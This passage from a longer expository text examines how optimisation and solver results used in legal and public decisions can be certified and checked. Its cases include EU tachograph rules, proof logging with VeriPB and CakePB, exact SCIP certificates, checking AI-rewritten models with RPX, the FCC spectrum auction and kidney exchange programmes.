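If long periods always count in the week they begin, the driver broke the law in week 1. If they always count in the week they end, which is the rule in Müller and Joosten's automaton, the driver broke it in week 3. There is no breach only if the week can be chosen separately for each period that crosses from one week into the next. Tachograph programs differ in how they assign these periods. Müller and Joosten report, citing a personal communication, that one program, Police Controller, lets its user either fix the choice or have the program minimise the fine.

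Minimising the fine looks like another hard search. Each crossing can count in two weeks, so k crossings allow 2ᵏ assignments, and 50 crossings allow more than 10¹⁵. But a crossing affects only the two weeks it touches, so a program can go through the record from left to right and remember just two numbers at the end of each week. Let E be the lowest total fine so far if the latest crossing counts in the earlier week, and L the lowest if it counts in the later one. If the next week has a long periods wholly inside it and F(c) is the fine for a week with c long periods, the new values are

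E′ = min(E + F(a + 1), L + F(a + 2))

L′ = min(E + F(a), L + F(a + 1)).

In the example, let the fine be one unit for each long period beyond two. After week 1, E is 1 and L is 0. After week 2, both are 0. Week 3 has no crossing at its end, so the lowest fine is the smaller of E + F(2) and L + F(3), which is 0. The program can also recover the assignment if it records which option gave each minimum. The method always finds the lowest fine because earlier choices affect later weeks only through the position of the latest crossing. For 50 crossings it needs about 200 additions. It would have to store more information if the fine for one week depended on breaches in others, as with a surcharge for repeat offenders.

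If drivers may choose, a supervisor can check either verdict without repeating this calculation. An assignment with at most two long periods in every week proves that the record complies with Article 6.1. A run of m consecutive weeks with more than 2m long periods wholly inside it proves a breach, since those weeks may contain only 2m. Hall's theorem, which applied earlier to applicants and jobs, guarantees that such a run exists whenever there is no legal assignment.

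The Regulation explicitly allows a weekly rest that falls in two weeks to count towards either week, but not both. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018) describes a driver with five weekly rests in six weeks. A plausible program goes through the weeks in order, assigns each the first available rest, and fines the driver for the first week left without one. In the paper's example, this is the week in which the driver rested most. The driver did break the rule, because five rests cannot cover six weeks, but the breach concerns the six weeks as a whole rather than the week named on the fine.

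The rules on making up for short weekly rests can connect weeks that are even further apart. Suppose a driver rests for 44 hours one week and exactly 45 in each of the following weeks. If the driver takes the missing hour from a later rest, that rest falls to 44 hours and an hour is still missing. Jespersen and colleagues show that the missing hour can be carried forward through any number of weeks until there is another shortened rest, which makes the record illegal. If an inspector removes either the first week or the last, the remaining weeks can be legal. Drivers have to keep their records for only a year, so the week that caused the breach may no longer be on file.

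### Correct proofs about different laws

Each program in the example of the two crossings could issue a proof along with its verdict, and every proof could be correct. One would show a breach in week 1, another a breach in week 3, and a third that there was no breach. The verdicts differ because the programs follow different *specifications*, meaning exact mathematical statements of what the law requires the software to do. Joosten and Montoya García conclude that tachograph readers which make different choices "implement different laws". The verdict of such a program depends on the interpretation of the law it implements, even if an authority has thoroughly tested and approved the program.

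A proof that a plan is optimal also holds only for a particular specification. A scheduler that may assign each crossing freely has more legal weeks to choose from than one bound by a fixed rule, so it can sometimes schedule more driving by using plans that the fixed rule forbids. A scheduler that optimises better is therefore more likely to produce a plan that depends on the disputed reading.

Specifications can also omit rules altogether. Goel's *Legal aspects in road transport optimization in Europe* examines methods for planning lorry routes under Regulation 561 and a related directive on working time. In 2010, two groups of researchers published methods that they said followed all the rules on drivers in both laws, but both groups left out the directive's limits on night work. In most member states, those limits restrict a driver who works at night to eight or ten hours of work in any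 24. Goel found the same omission in all later methods known to him, so their schedules were likely to be illegal in practice. On a long trip, a lorry arrives sooner under a plan that ignores the limits, but a standard risk calculator gives that plan a 33 per cent higher accident risk than one with no night work. A solver could correctly prove such a plan optimal because the specification it was given left out the limits.

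Müller and Joosten's automaton appears to contain an error of its own. It stores the previous week's driving time to enforce the limit of 90 hours in two weeks, but the published version checks the two-week total only at the end of the record. A driver with weekly totals of 56, 56, 30 and 30 hours would pass this check, although the first two weeks add up to 112. Running the same check at the end of every week would easily fix the error, but a program that matched the published automaton exactly would also miss the breach.

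### Should the law itself be formal?

Someone has to choose between the readings before the software can run. Merigoux points out that defendants in an ordinary trial can argue for their own interpretation until a judge decides. When a program applies the law, they are bound by the interpretation its designers built in. Jespersen and colleagues object that programmers are then deciding what the law is, and propose writing laws of this kind in mathematical language from the start.

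Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, compare the two options without taking a side, using five principles: public bodies must act within the law, people must be able to foresee its consequences, decisions must not be arbitrary, authorities must give reasons, and official texts must be clear.

A formal text has one meaning, so programs from different private suppliers should give the same verdict on the same record. A programmer can also prove that the code matches the law and check the proof with a proof assistant, a small and well-tested program. The public then has to trust the proof assistant instead of every program that enforces a law. Jespersen and colleagues add that legislators could test a formal draft for contradictions before passing it.

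The main objection to a formal text is that most drivers, police officers and judges could not read it. People cannot easily foresee the consequences of a text they do not understand, or challenge a decision based on it. A description of how a program works also does not explain why an authority reached a particular decision on particular facts. Ordinary language makes it easier to write the reasons for a decision, although Guintchev and colleagues warn that these reasons may not match what the software did. They also note that no mathematical proof can show that a formal text expresses what the legislators intended.

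Guintchev and colleagues translate Article 6.1 into two lines of Gallina, the language of the Rocq proof assistant. A list of daily driving times passes if no entry exceeds ten hours and at most two exceed nine. But the two lines rely on a separate definition of what counts as a week's list, which they leave unwritten, and the answer to the question of the Sunday crossing depends on that definition. The formal version therefore does not yet answer the question, but anyone who wants to run it must first write the definition and choose an answer.

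Once someone has noticed the gap, one more sentence of ordinary language in the Regulation would close it, such as "a driving period counts in the week in which it begins". Jespersen and colleagues reword Article 6.1 more clearly in plain English, limiting every daily driving time to ten hours and allowing at most two per week to exceed nine, but their version leaves the same gap. Legislators could use a formal draft to find such omissions, then publish it alongside the ordinary text. They would still have to decide which version prevails if the two differ, as the automaton and the Regulation do on the 90-hour limit.

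## Benchmark experiments: proofs that a checker can verify

Even when everyone agrees on the specification, a supervisor still needs to know whether the solver found the best outcome the specification allows. The solver can provide evidence by issuing a *certificate*, which is data that lets a much simpler program, the *checker*, confirm the claim without solving the problem again. A certificate of optimality consists of the outcome, which shows that a result this good is possible, and a proof of a matching bound, which shows that no better result is possible.

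Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, study automated planning, in which software looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their design uses two separate checkers. One runs through the plan to confirm that it reaches the goal and to add up its cost, and the other checks the proof that no plan costs less. Planning researchers routinely use the first kind of checker, but Dold and colleagues write that certifying optimality "is still in its infancy".

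### A three-line proof

In a kidney exchange, each patient comes with a willing donor whose kidney is unsuitable, and two such pairs can swap donors. Suppose there are three pairs, any two of which could swap, and the exchange allows only swaps between two pairs. Each pair can take part in at most one swap, so any two of the three possible swaps conflict. Let x, y and z each be 1 if the swap in question goes ahead and 0 if it does not. The conflicts are then

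x + y ≤ 1

y + z ≤ 1

x + z ≤ 1.

The proof that at most one swap can go ahead takes three lines:

1. Add the three inequalities: 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3.
2. Halve both sides: x + y + z ≤ 1.5.
3. Round down, because the number of swaps is a whole number: x + y + z ≤ 1.

Any single swap reaches this bound, so it is optimal. The proof needs the rounding step because setting x, y and z to one half satisfies all three conflict inequalities and gives a total of 1.5. Adding and scaling the inequalities therefore cannot produce a bound below 1.5.

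The method extends to larger groups. Suppose a proof has established that at most one of k swaps can go ahead, and another swap conflicts with each of them. Multiplying the established inequality by k − 1 and adding the k new conflicts gives an inequality in which each of the k + 1 swaps appears k times on the left and the number on the right is 2k − 1. Dividing by k and rounding down leaves 1 on the right, so at most one of the k + 1 swaps can go ahead. For 100 swaps that all conflict with one another, 98 such steps prove that at most one can go ahead, using each of the 4,950 conflicts once. Trying every combination of swaps would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

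These operations never exclude an outcome that obeys the original rules. A checker that only adds, multiplies, divides and rounds can therefore verify the proof, whatever method the solver used to find it.

Oertel (2026), in *Certifying Combinatorial Optimization*, uses the same operations to correct a chatbot. Two people going camping for a week need at least 700 grams of protein and 4,060 grams of carbohydrates, and the shop sells only one-kilogram packs of three foods:

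| Food | Price in kronor | Protein | Carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 60 | 100 g | 750 g |
| Peanuts | 40 | 300 g | 150 g |
| Lentils | 50 | 200 g | 450 g |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, answered that the cheapest choice was four packs of rice and three of lentils, for 390 kronor. That is enough food, but so are five packs of rice and one of lentils, which cost 350 kronor. To prove that nothing is cheaper, let r, p and q be the numbers of packs of rice, peanuts and lentils. Dividing the protein requirement by 100 gives r + 3p + 2q ≥ 7. Dividing the carbohydrate requirement by 150 shows that 5r + p + 3q is at least 27.07, and since the packs are whole, it is at least 28. Adding the two inequalities gives 6r + 4p + 5q ≥ 35. The price in kronor is ten times the left-hand side, so it is at least 350.

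### Why solvers log their reasoning

Specialised solvers also make false claims of optimality. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, by Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, cites four studies as evidence that even the most mature solvers sometimes return outcomes that break the rules, or wrongly report that an outcome is optimal or that none exists. A fast solver combines many techniques, and a mistake in any of them can make it skip the part of the search that contains the best outcome. The outcome it returns may still obey every rule, so inspecting it would not reveal the mistake. Running the same solver again would probably repeat the mistake.

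Oertel compares three remedies. Testing can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. Programmers could instead prove that the whole solver is correct, but the most advanced attempt, a solver for logic problems called IsaSAT, performs far worse than other modern solvers. The third remedy is *proof logging*, in which the solver records each step of its reasoning as it runs. A checker can then use this *proof log* to confirm the answer to that one case. The log doesn't show that the solver will be right next time, but a supervisor reviewing a single decision doesn't need to know that.

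A solver can prove in its log that an outcome is optimal by deriving a contradiction. When the solver finds an outcome, it records the outcome in the log, and the checker confirms that the outcome obeys the rules. The checker then adds a rule that any further outcome must be better. If the solver can then derive a contradiction from the rules, no better outcome exists. In the kidney example, the solver records a single swap, so the new rule is x + y + z ≥ 2. Combining this with x + y + z ≤ 1 gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1.

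The same method can prove that no outcome satisfies all the rules. *Certifying Correctness for Combinatorial Algorithms* (Gocht, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which two countries want to vaccinate 12 million people within three months but receive at most 3 million doses a month. Dividing by three shows that they need at least 4 million doses a month, and combining this with the limit of 3 million again gives 0 ≥ 1. An authority that rejects a request as impossible could attach such a proof.

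A solver can also end its log early. According to Koops and colleagues, the checker can then confirm the best outcome and the best bound found up to that point. An authority that runs out of time can therefore still certify its optimality gap.

How much the solver has to write depends on the kind of reasoning it uses. For SAT, it can just list the new logical conditions it derives. The checker tests each one by assuming the opposite and following the forced consequences until they contradict each other. Inequalities often need more explanation. To test x + y + z ≤ 1, the checker would assume that at least two of the three swaps go ahead. Neither this assumption nor any single conflict determines whether a particular swap happens, so the checker can't reach a contradiction. The solver therefore has to record which inequalities to add and what to divide by.

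### VeriPB and CakePB

Koops and colleagues work on *pseudo-Boolean* problems, in which every choice is yes or no and the rules and the objective are weighted sums of those choices. The kidney swaps are a small example. VeriPB checks the solver's log, works out any steps the solver left for it, and writes a more detailed proof that a program can check without searching. CakePB then checks this proof.

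CakePB is formally verified, which means that its developers have a computer-checked proof that if CakePB accepts a log, the log's conclusion is true of the problem in the input file. The guarantee covers the machine code that the processor runs as well as the source code. VeriPB has no such guarantee and does not need one, because a mistake in VeriPB could lead CakePB to reject a true claim but not to accept a false one.

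A supervisor who uses CakePB therefore does not have to trust the solver or VeriPB. The supervisor must still trust the software that checked the proof about CakePB, the computer that runs CakePB, and the input file. But these stay much the same from one decision to the next, whereas solvers change with every release.

Adding logging to an existing solver takes a lot of work. The solver Sat4j is more than 20 years old and has over 30 ways of representing a rule, each with its own simplifications. If the solver simplifies an inequality without logging the change, later steps in the log no longer match and the checker rejects them. Koops and colleagues had to account for all such changes without breaking the many other programs that depend on Sat4j.

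The work also uncovered errors that extensive testing had missed. In the solver RoundingSat, one formula produced coefficients that were too large in certain cases. Another set the limit at the best value found so far, when it should have required an improvement of at least one. Neither error could produce a false result, but both made the solver's reasoning weaker than intended. Koops and colleagues found them because the inequalities in the log differed from those in the solver's memory.

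### An experiment on 875 competition problems

Koops and colleagues tested the whole process on problems from a 2024 solver competition, of which 397 asked only whether a feasible outcome exists and 478 asked for the best one. They used computers with 14 gigabytes of available memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space. They first ran each solver for up to an hour without logging. They then repeated the successful runs with logging on and checked the logs.

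RoundingSat solved 555 of the 875 problems. Logging added a median of 2.7 per cent to its running time, and 46.2 per cent in the worst case. The checkers confirmed 545 of the 555 results, the slowest in about three and a quarter hours. The other ten were not verified because one log was too large for the disk, VeriPB ran out of memory on seven, and CakePB ran out of memory on two.

Checking took a median of 1.43 times as long as solving. The factor was at most 9.22 for 95 per cent of the problems, and the highest was 19.17. Checking is slow because the log records the reasoning behind the whole search, and the checker has to go through all of it. In most cases a supervisor would have needed more computing time than the authority, so by that measure alone the verification asymmetry largely disappears in this experiment. Checking is still worthwhile because, unlike a second run of the solver,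 it replaces trust in a large and changing solver with trust in a small verified program.

The level of detail in the log greatly affected checking time. One version of Sat4j writes out its arithmetic in full, and the checkers confirmed all 322 of its results in a median of 0.54 times the solving time. Another version lists its conclusions without saying which earlier ones they depend on, so VeriPB has to search for them. Checking that version's logs took a median of 1.33 times the solving time, but one check took 338 times as long as solving, and VeriPB did not finish three others within ten hours. An authority could technically comply with a duty to provide proofs by issuing logs like these, so the duty would also need to limit checking time.

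These figures leave out the problems that RoundingSat could not solve within an hour. Of the 478 problems that asked for a best outcome, it solved 258, and the checkers verified 252 of those results, or 53 per cent of the 478. Most of the rest went unverified because RoundingSat had not solved them. Since no solving run lasted longer than an hour, the experiment also doesn't show how large the logs would be for runs lasting several days.

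### Exact arithmetic for mixed decisions

Scheduling power stations involves both yes-or-no choices, such as whether to start a station, and continuous quantities, such as its output. Optimisers call this kind of problem a *mixed-integer program*. Solvers for these problems almost always use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits, and they ignore rule violations below a small tolerance. The rounding errors can accumulate. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) explain in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* that such solvers cannot guarantee that these errors do not affect their results, and cannot issue certificates that others can verify independently.

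The problem also shows up in tests of SCIP, an open-source solver. Hojny and colleagues excluded runs with numerically inconsistent results when they compared versions 10.0 and 9.0. Their totals imply that they excluded one of 1,047 runs on linear problems, in which all rules are weighted sums, and 36 of 845 on problems with more complicated rules.

For linear problems, SCIP 10 has an exact mode that reads all data as exact fractions, so 0.333 is 333/1000, and allows no constraint violations, however small. Using fractions throughout would be slow, so the solver often uses floating-point numbers and always rounds them in the safe direction. For example, it may underestimate a minimum cost but never overestimates it. If the resulting bound is too weak, the solver can switch to fractions.

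In this mode SCIP can write a certificate in a format called VIPR. The file contains the problem, the best outcome, the claimed bounds and a list of derivation steps. The kidney example used two of the three kinds of step: adding inequalities with suitable multipliers, and rounding. The third is splitting into cases. For example, if a schedule costs at least €1 million both when a certain station runs and when it does not, then it always costs at least €1 million. Several checkers can read these files, and one is formally verified.

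The certificate does not cover how the solver simplifies the problem before the search, for instance by removing choices that it can already settle. VIPR cannot express all of this reasoning, so SCIP certifies the bound only for the simplified problem. A checker can also confirm that the final outcome is feasible for the original problem and has the stated value, but every check would still succeed if the simplification had wrongly removed the best outcome. A separate method can certify the simplification when all choices are yes or no and all the data are whole numbers, but a power schedule does not meet those conditions.

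Exact solving is also much slower. Hojny and colleagues ran SCIP three times on each problem in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection, with a limit of two hours. SCIP finished 342 of the runs in its default mode and 161 in exact mode. Among the runs that at least one mode finished, exact mode took on average almost 11 times as long. Most of this slowdown comes before anyone writes or checks a certificate, because many of SCIP's faster techniques do not yet have an exact version. An authority with a fixed deadline might have to choose between a better schedule without a proof and a worse one with a certified gap.

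### Fourteen gigabytes of certificates

Looney, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory*, used SCIP's exact mode on a question in pure mathematics about collections of sets that contain every subset of each of their members. In 1974 Vašek Chvátal conjectured that no selection of sets from such a collection in which every two overlap is larger than the largest selection in which all the sets share an element. With eight elements there are 2²⁵⁶ collections to consider, a number with 78 digits.

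Exact SCIP had settled the case of eight elements in 5.2 days, but without producing a certificate. Its developers estimated that one would exceed a terabyte, too large for the checker. Looney and colleagues divided the problem into 38 parts and obtained a certificate for each. The certificates total 14 gigabytes, and the checker confirmed them all in about 33 minutes of processor time. Solving the parts had taken about eleven and a half hours of computation, roughly twice as long as without certificates.

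Here checking was about twenty times faster than solving. Much of a solver's work is finding which inequalities to combine and what to multiply them by. A checker reads the multipliers from a file, so it only has to do the arithmetic.

But the 38 certificates do not prove the whole result. The division into parts relies on symmetry, so if renaming the elements turns one case into another, only one of them needs checking. Looney and colleagues proved on paper that this method is valid and used a short program to confirm that the parts cover every case, but they have no certificate for this step. They suggest that the certificates are so much smaller than a terabyte partly because some of the reasoning took place in the division. A supervisor who receives a compact certificate should therefore ask what reasoning took place outside it.

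A certificate can be useful even if nobody can read it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

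### Models rewritten by AI agents

Solvers are often given a rewritten version of the model that an authority first wrote. An equivalent model with fewer choices or rules can be far easier to solve, and AI agents can now produce such rewritings. An agent that leaves out a rule by mistake may also make the model easier to solve, so the mistake can look like an improvement. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such rewritings. It takes the original model, the rewritten model and a certificate, and does not need to solve either model.

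RPX accepts a rewriting only if the certificate shows how to convert every feasible outcome of each model into a feasible outcome of the other that is at least as good. The two models therefore have the same optimal value. If the best outcome of the original costs 100, the rewritten model has an outcome that costs 100 or less. It cannot have one that costs less, because converting that outcome back would give the original model an outcome that costs less than 100.

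The new model may have different feasible outcomes from the original. In an example from the paper, goods have to travel over two links in a row. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each unit delivered earns 2, up to two units. In the original model, each link can be opened separately. The agent replaces these two decisions with a single choice between opening both links for 3 and opening neither. This rules out opening only one link, which would just waste money. In both models, the best plan delivers two units for a profit of 1.

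The drawback of this flexibility for supervisors is that a rewriting can preserve the optimal value while changing who benefits. With Anna and Ben's five items, an equal division can give the 8 and the 7 to either partner. Suppose an agent adds a rule that Ben always gets the 8. If a division breaks this rule, swapping the partners' shares makes it obey the rule without changing the difference between them. The rewriting therefore meets RPX's criterion, even though it settles every tie over the most valuable item in Ben's favour.

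Bai and colleagues tested RPX on 240 pairs of models, each containing an original model and an AI agent's rewrite of it. There was one pair for each problem in an updated version of the MIPLIB benchmark. RPX certified all 240 rewrites. The median check took 0.312 seconds on an ordinary computer, and the longest took 57.8 seconds. The agent reduced the largest original model from 27.3 million non-zero coefficients to 138,331, and RPX checked the change in about ten seconds. In another case, the agent combined shipments from the same source and cut 2,550 variables to 850. The certificate shows how to recover the separate deliveries to each destination.

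The times exclude preparing the certificates and reading the models from text files. Bai and colleagues prepared the certificates after selecting the rewritten models. The experiment therefore shows that RPX can check a wide range of correct rewritings, but it does not measure how often an agent's rewriting is correct.

Bai and colleagues tested whether RPX would accept bad evidence by giving it 12,544 invalid certificates, with faults such as wrong arithmetic or missing cases. It rejected all of them, as well as all 240 certificates that they paired with the wrong models. These are strong results for the kinds of fault they tried, but unlike CakePB, RPX is not formally verified, so an error in its 3,893 lines of code could still let a false certificate through.

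Certificates from RPX and from a solver can be combined. Suppose RPX has certified a rewriting and an exact solver has proved that the new model's lowest cost is 100. The original model's lowest cost is then also 100. If the authority presents an outcome of the original model that costs 100, the supervisor can check its feasibility and cost directly and conclude that it is optimal. No general tool yet converts a solver's outcome back into the original model, although the certificate contains the instructions.

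None of this shows that the original model was right. Bai and colleagues state that the translation of an ordinary-language description into a model needs separate validation. If a model for planning lorry routes leaves out the limits on night work, a certified rewriting of that model leaves them out too.

### From the case file to the checker

The input file can be wrong even when the law is clear. Suppose a clerk in the kidney exchange enters x + y ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1 but forgets the third conflict, x + z ≤ 1. The solver then recommends swaps x and z together. It can prove that this plan is optimal for the file by adding x + y ≤ 1 to z ≤ 1, which gives x + y + z ≤ 2. The proof is valid, but the plan uses one donor twice, an error the hospital will notice.

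An unnecessary rule is harder to discover. If the clerk wrongly records a conflict between two compatible swaps, the solver may arrange fewer transplants than it could have. The plan still comes with a valid proof of optimality, and the patients who miss out have no obvious reason to complain. Comparing the plan with the case file would not reveal the mistake, because the plan breaks no real rule. The supervisor has to compare the rules in the input file with the case file, or generate the input file independently.

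Some of this work can itself be verified. Oertel and colleagues have built formally verified programs that translate certain questions about networks into the inequalities that CakePB checks, so a supervisor can give the checker the network itself. For the dean with 400 applicants, the network would be the list of incompatible pairs. Someone still has to make sure the list is accurate, but it is much easier to read than the inequalities.

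When a checker rejects a certificate, the decision may still be right. According to Oertel, the solver may have given a wrong answer, given a right answer with a faulty certificate, or stopped before finishing the log, or the checker may contain an error. A rejection leaves the authority's claim unproved, so the supervisor can ask for a new certificate, perhaps from a different solver.

Unless NP = coNP, no certificate scheme for an NP-hard problem can have short certificates for every case, however good the checker is. Dold and colleagues list efficient verification among the properties that a good certificate should have, but they measure the checker's running time against the size of the certificate as well as the problem. By that standard, a checker that takes weeks to read an enormous certificate can still count as efficient, so a supervisor would need limits on certificate size and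 checking time, stated in gigabytes and hours.

All these experiments used competition problems, benchmark collections or pure mathematics, so they do not directly show how certification would work in a public body. The main track of the annual SAT competition made proofs compulsory more than a decade ago, and Oertel credits mainly this rule with making proofs standard for SAT solvers. A public body would face questions that do not arise in a competition, such as how long to store a log of more than 100 gigabytes in case someone appeals. It would also have to give the supervisor the full input, which for a kidney exchange includes medical data, unless it used a zero-knowledge proof to show that a valid certificate exists without revealing anything else.

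## Deployed systems: spectrum, kidneys and electricity

Public bodies already use solvers to make decisions of this kind, under deadlines and with money or lives at stake. In the United States, one helped set the prices that the government paid for television licences. Others select kidney transplants and schedule power stations. Checking that an outcome obeys the rules is fairly easy in these systems. Finding out whether a better outcome existed is harder, and finding out whether the parties were treated alike is hardest.

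### A channel for every station

In March 2016 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began an auction to move radio frequencies from television to mobile internet. The auction had raised $19.8 billion by April 2017, as Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown report in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2018). $10.05 billion of this went to 175 broadcasters that gave up their licences. A 2012 law guaranteed every other station a channel free of interference, but not necessarily its old one, so the FCC had to fit the remaining stations into fewer channels.

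The FCC first offered each broadcaster a high price for its licence. Before lowering an offer, the FCC's software checked whether the station could still have a channel alongside all the stations that had already left the auction. If it could, the FCC lowered the offer, and the station could either accept or leave the auction and stay on air. If it couldn't, the FCC froze the price, because it no longer had a channel to give the station instead of buying its licence.

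The FCC's auction asked a solver tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about whether a channel plan existed, rather than asking it for the best set of licences to buy. In a notice before the auction, summarised in TV Technology's *FCC Favors Feasibility Repacking Model*, FCC staff argued that finding the best set would take too long during bidding. Checking whether a plan exists is quicker, and they suggested optimising the plan after bidding ended.

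Each question was still NP-hard. The rules cover 2,990 stations in the US and Canada and list 2,575,466 pairs of assignments that would cause harmful interference, such as two neighbouring stations on the same channel. The answer to one question affected the next, so the software had to take them in order, with a time limit of minutes for each. The FCC used a solver called SATFC, which runs eight search methods in parallel.

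Newman and colleagues tested SATFC on 20 simulated national auctions with a limit of one minute per question. Most questions were trivial, because the new station fitted straight into the previous channel plan. They drew a sample of 10,000 from the rest. The answer was yes for 9,482 and no for 121, and SATFC ran out of time on the other 397, a success rate of 96.03 per cent. The rate was 99.902 per cent with the trivial questions included. *Solving the Station Repacking Problem* (Fréchette, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2016) reported a rate of 99.6 per cent for the harder questions in an earlier test on problems from the FCC's own simulations. All these figures come from simulations, so they do not show how often the solver timed out in the real auction.

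The auction treated a timeout as a no. Fréchette and colleagues explain that a false yes could leave the FCC with no channel for a station it had promised one, while a false no only stops a price from falling. Still, they estimated that a single unsolved question could cost the government millions of dollars.

Small differences in the success rate can therefore be expensive. Newman and colleagues reran their simulated auctions with other programs in place of SATFC:

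| Program | Questions answered | Average extra cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 99.902% | – |
| PicoSAT, a standard logic solver | 99.765% | $987 million |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimiser | 99.743% | $2.39 billion |
| Trivial check only | 98.031% | $5.11 billion |

The amounts depend on a model of what each licence was worth to its owner and on the assumption that stations do not bid strategically. But an auditor who knew only that a program had answered 99.7 per cent of its questions would not have known that the unanswered 0.3 per cent might cost a billion dollars or more.

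### Checking the solver's yes, no and timeout

When SATFC returns a yes, it also returns a channel plan. Anyone with the plan can use a computer to check it against the public list of forbidden pairs almost instantly. The supervisor therefore does not have to trust SATFC when it returns a yes, which matters because a false yes is the error that could wreck the auction.

A "no" answer sometimes has a short explanation too. Channels 14 to 36 provide only 23 channels, so 24 stations cannot fit if every pair of them would interfere on the same channel. Other "no" answers may need a long argument, which a supervisor could check only if the solver had kept a proof log.

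A search that times out produces no proof to log. In the sample of harder questions, 518 answers would have frozen a price, and 397 of those, or 77 per cent, were timeouts. Even perfect proof logging would therefore have justified fewer than a quarter of the freezes. A supervisor can, however, run the same question again later, allowing days instead of a minute. If this longer search finds a channel plan, the plan proves that the price should have continued to fall.

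Someone would have to want an audit, but the owner of a station with a frozen price has no reason to complain, because the owner gets more money and the government bears the loss. The FCC published the interference rules and the solver's code, but outsiders could not have repeated the checks during the auction because the law kept the bids secret for two years.

Nobody could compute the best possible outcome for the whole country to compare with the auction's result. Newman and colleagues could do so for 218 stations around New York. In 20 simulated cases there, the stations that lost their place on air were worth on average 4.8 per cent more to their owners than in the best possible outcome. That is reassuring for the region, but the comparison does not extend to the whole country, which has far more stations.

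### Cycles and chains of kidneys

The earlier kidney exchange example allowed only swaps between two patient-donor pairs. Many programmes also allow longer *cycles*, in which each pair's donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient and the last donor gives to the first patient. A *chain* starts when an altruistic donor, who has no patient of their own, gives to the first pair's patient. Each pair's donor then gives to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to someone on the general waiting list or waits for the next round of matching.

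Programmes limit the length of cycles for practical reasons, which Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025) describe in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*. Hospitals usually perform all the operations in a cycle at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A long cycle therefore needs many surgical teams, and the whole cycle may collapse if one person falls ill. Chains can be longer because each patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one.

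These limits make the problem hard. There are fast methods for finding the largest possible number of transplants if only two-way swaps are allowed, or if cycles may have any length. In the second case, a program can match donors to patients one-to-one, counting a donor matched to their own patient as no transplant. Following each donor to the matched patient, and then to that patient's own donor, always leads back to the start, so the matching consists of cycles. But one of them might involve 50 pairs. Cutting it into cycles of three may be impossible, and the best plan with short cycles may be completely different. The problem is NP-hard for any fixed limit of three or more pairs.

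A supervisor can still recompute the result. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) report that an ordinary laptop took about ten seconds to complete a task that involves finding many optimal plans for a pool of 200 pairs and ten altruistic donors. Barkel and colleagues have published code for many ways of modelling the problem. A supervisor with access to the medical data could therefore run an independent model on a different solver and compare the number of transplants. If the totals differ and the larger plan is feasible, the program that produced the smaller plan is wrong. Otherwise, the error is in the program that produced the larger one.

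After the software chooses a plan, laboratories and doctors check its feasibility thoroughly. Laboratories test the patients' blood against the donors' cells, and doctors and ethics bodies review the transplants. In the UK, about 69 per cent of the transplants selected between 2019 and 2023 went ahead. These checks can stop a transplant that should not happen, but they are not designed to find one that the software overlooked.

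### Ranked objectives

Most programmes want more than the largest number of transplants, so they rank several objectives. Spain's programme, as Barkel and colleagues describe it, works through four:

1. Find the largest possible number of transplants.
2. Among plans with that number, find those with the most separate cycles and chains, which keeps each of them short.
3. Among these, prefer plans with the most alternative matches to fall back on if someone drops out.
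4. Among the plans still left, choose one with the highest total score for the individual transplants.

Each result becomes a constraint on the next step. To certify the final plan, a supervisor would need a bound for each of the four objectives, calculated with the earlier results held fixed. If the solver wrongly gives 40 transplants as the maximum in the first step when 41 are possible, the proofs for the other three steps can all be valid and still apply to the wrong set of plans.

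Who benefits depends on the order of the objectives. Highly sensitised patients have antibodies against the tissue of most donors. *Conflicting objectives in kidney exchange* (Kratz, 2024) lists eight European programmes that give these patients priority, including those of the UK, Spain and Scandinavia. Usually this priority only breaks ties between plans with the same number of transplants. A recent Dutch pilot reversed the order and first maximised transplants for certain highly sensitised patients.

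With two-way swaps alone, a programme can always respect the priorities and still achieve the largest possible number of transplants. Longer cycles can create a conflict between these aims. Suppose pair 2 can either swap with pair 1 or join a three-way cycle with pairs 3 and 4. The cycle gives three transplants and the swap only two, so a programme that puts the total first will never choose pair 1's patient, however urgent the case. Kratz shows that programmes could allow some three-way cycles without this conflict, such as those in which any two of the three pairs could also swap directly. According to Kratz, no existing programme that permits cycles or chains avoids the conflict altogether.

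Chang and colleagues prove that any patient who, like the one in pair 1, belongs to some two-way or three-way cycle can be included in a plan with at most three fewer transplants than the maximum. In about half of their 25 test pools, they could give every such patient some chance of a transplant using only plans that fell at most one short of the maximum.

The plan with the largest total in one round may not lead to the largest total over a year. Barkel and colleagues describe simulations in which programmes did better by holding back easy-to-match donors until they could help hard-to-match patients. A proof that a plan is optimal for this month therefore does not show that it is best for the year.

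### Ties between patients

When several plans are equally good under every objective, the solver returns only one. In the earlier example, any two of the three pairs could swap, but only one swap can go ahead, so each of the three optimal plans leaves out a different patient. A solver that always starts with the first pair on the list might leave out the third pair every time.

This happens with real solvers. Barkel and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Demeulemeester and colleagues found that a general-purpose solver was more likely to return some optimal plans than others. It tended to leave out certain patients because of the order of the data and the software's internal workings, although nobody had chosen to disadvantage them.

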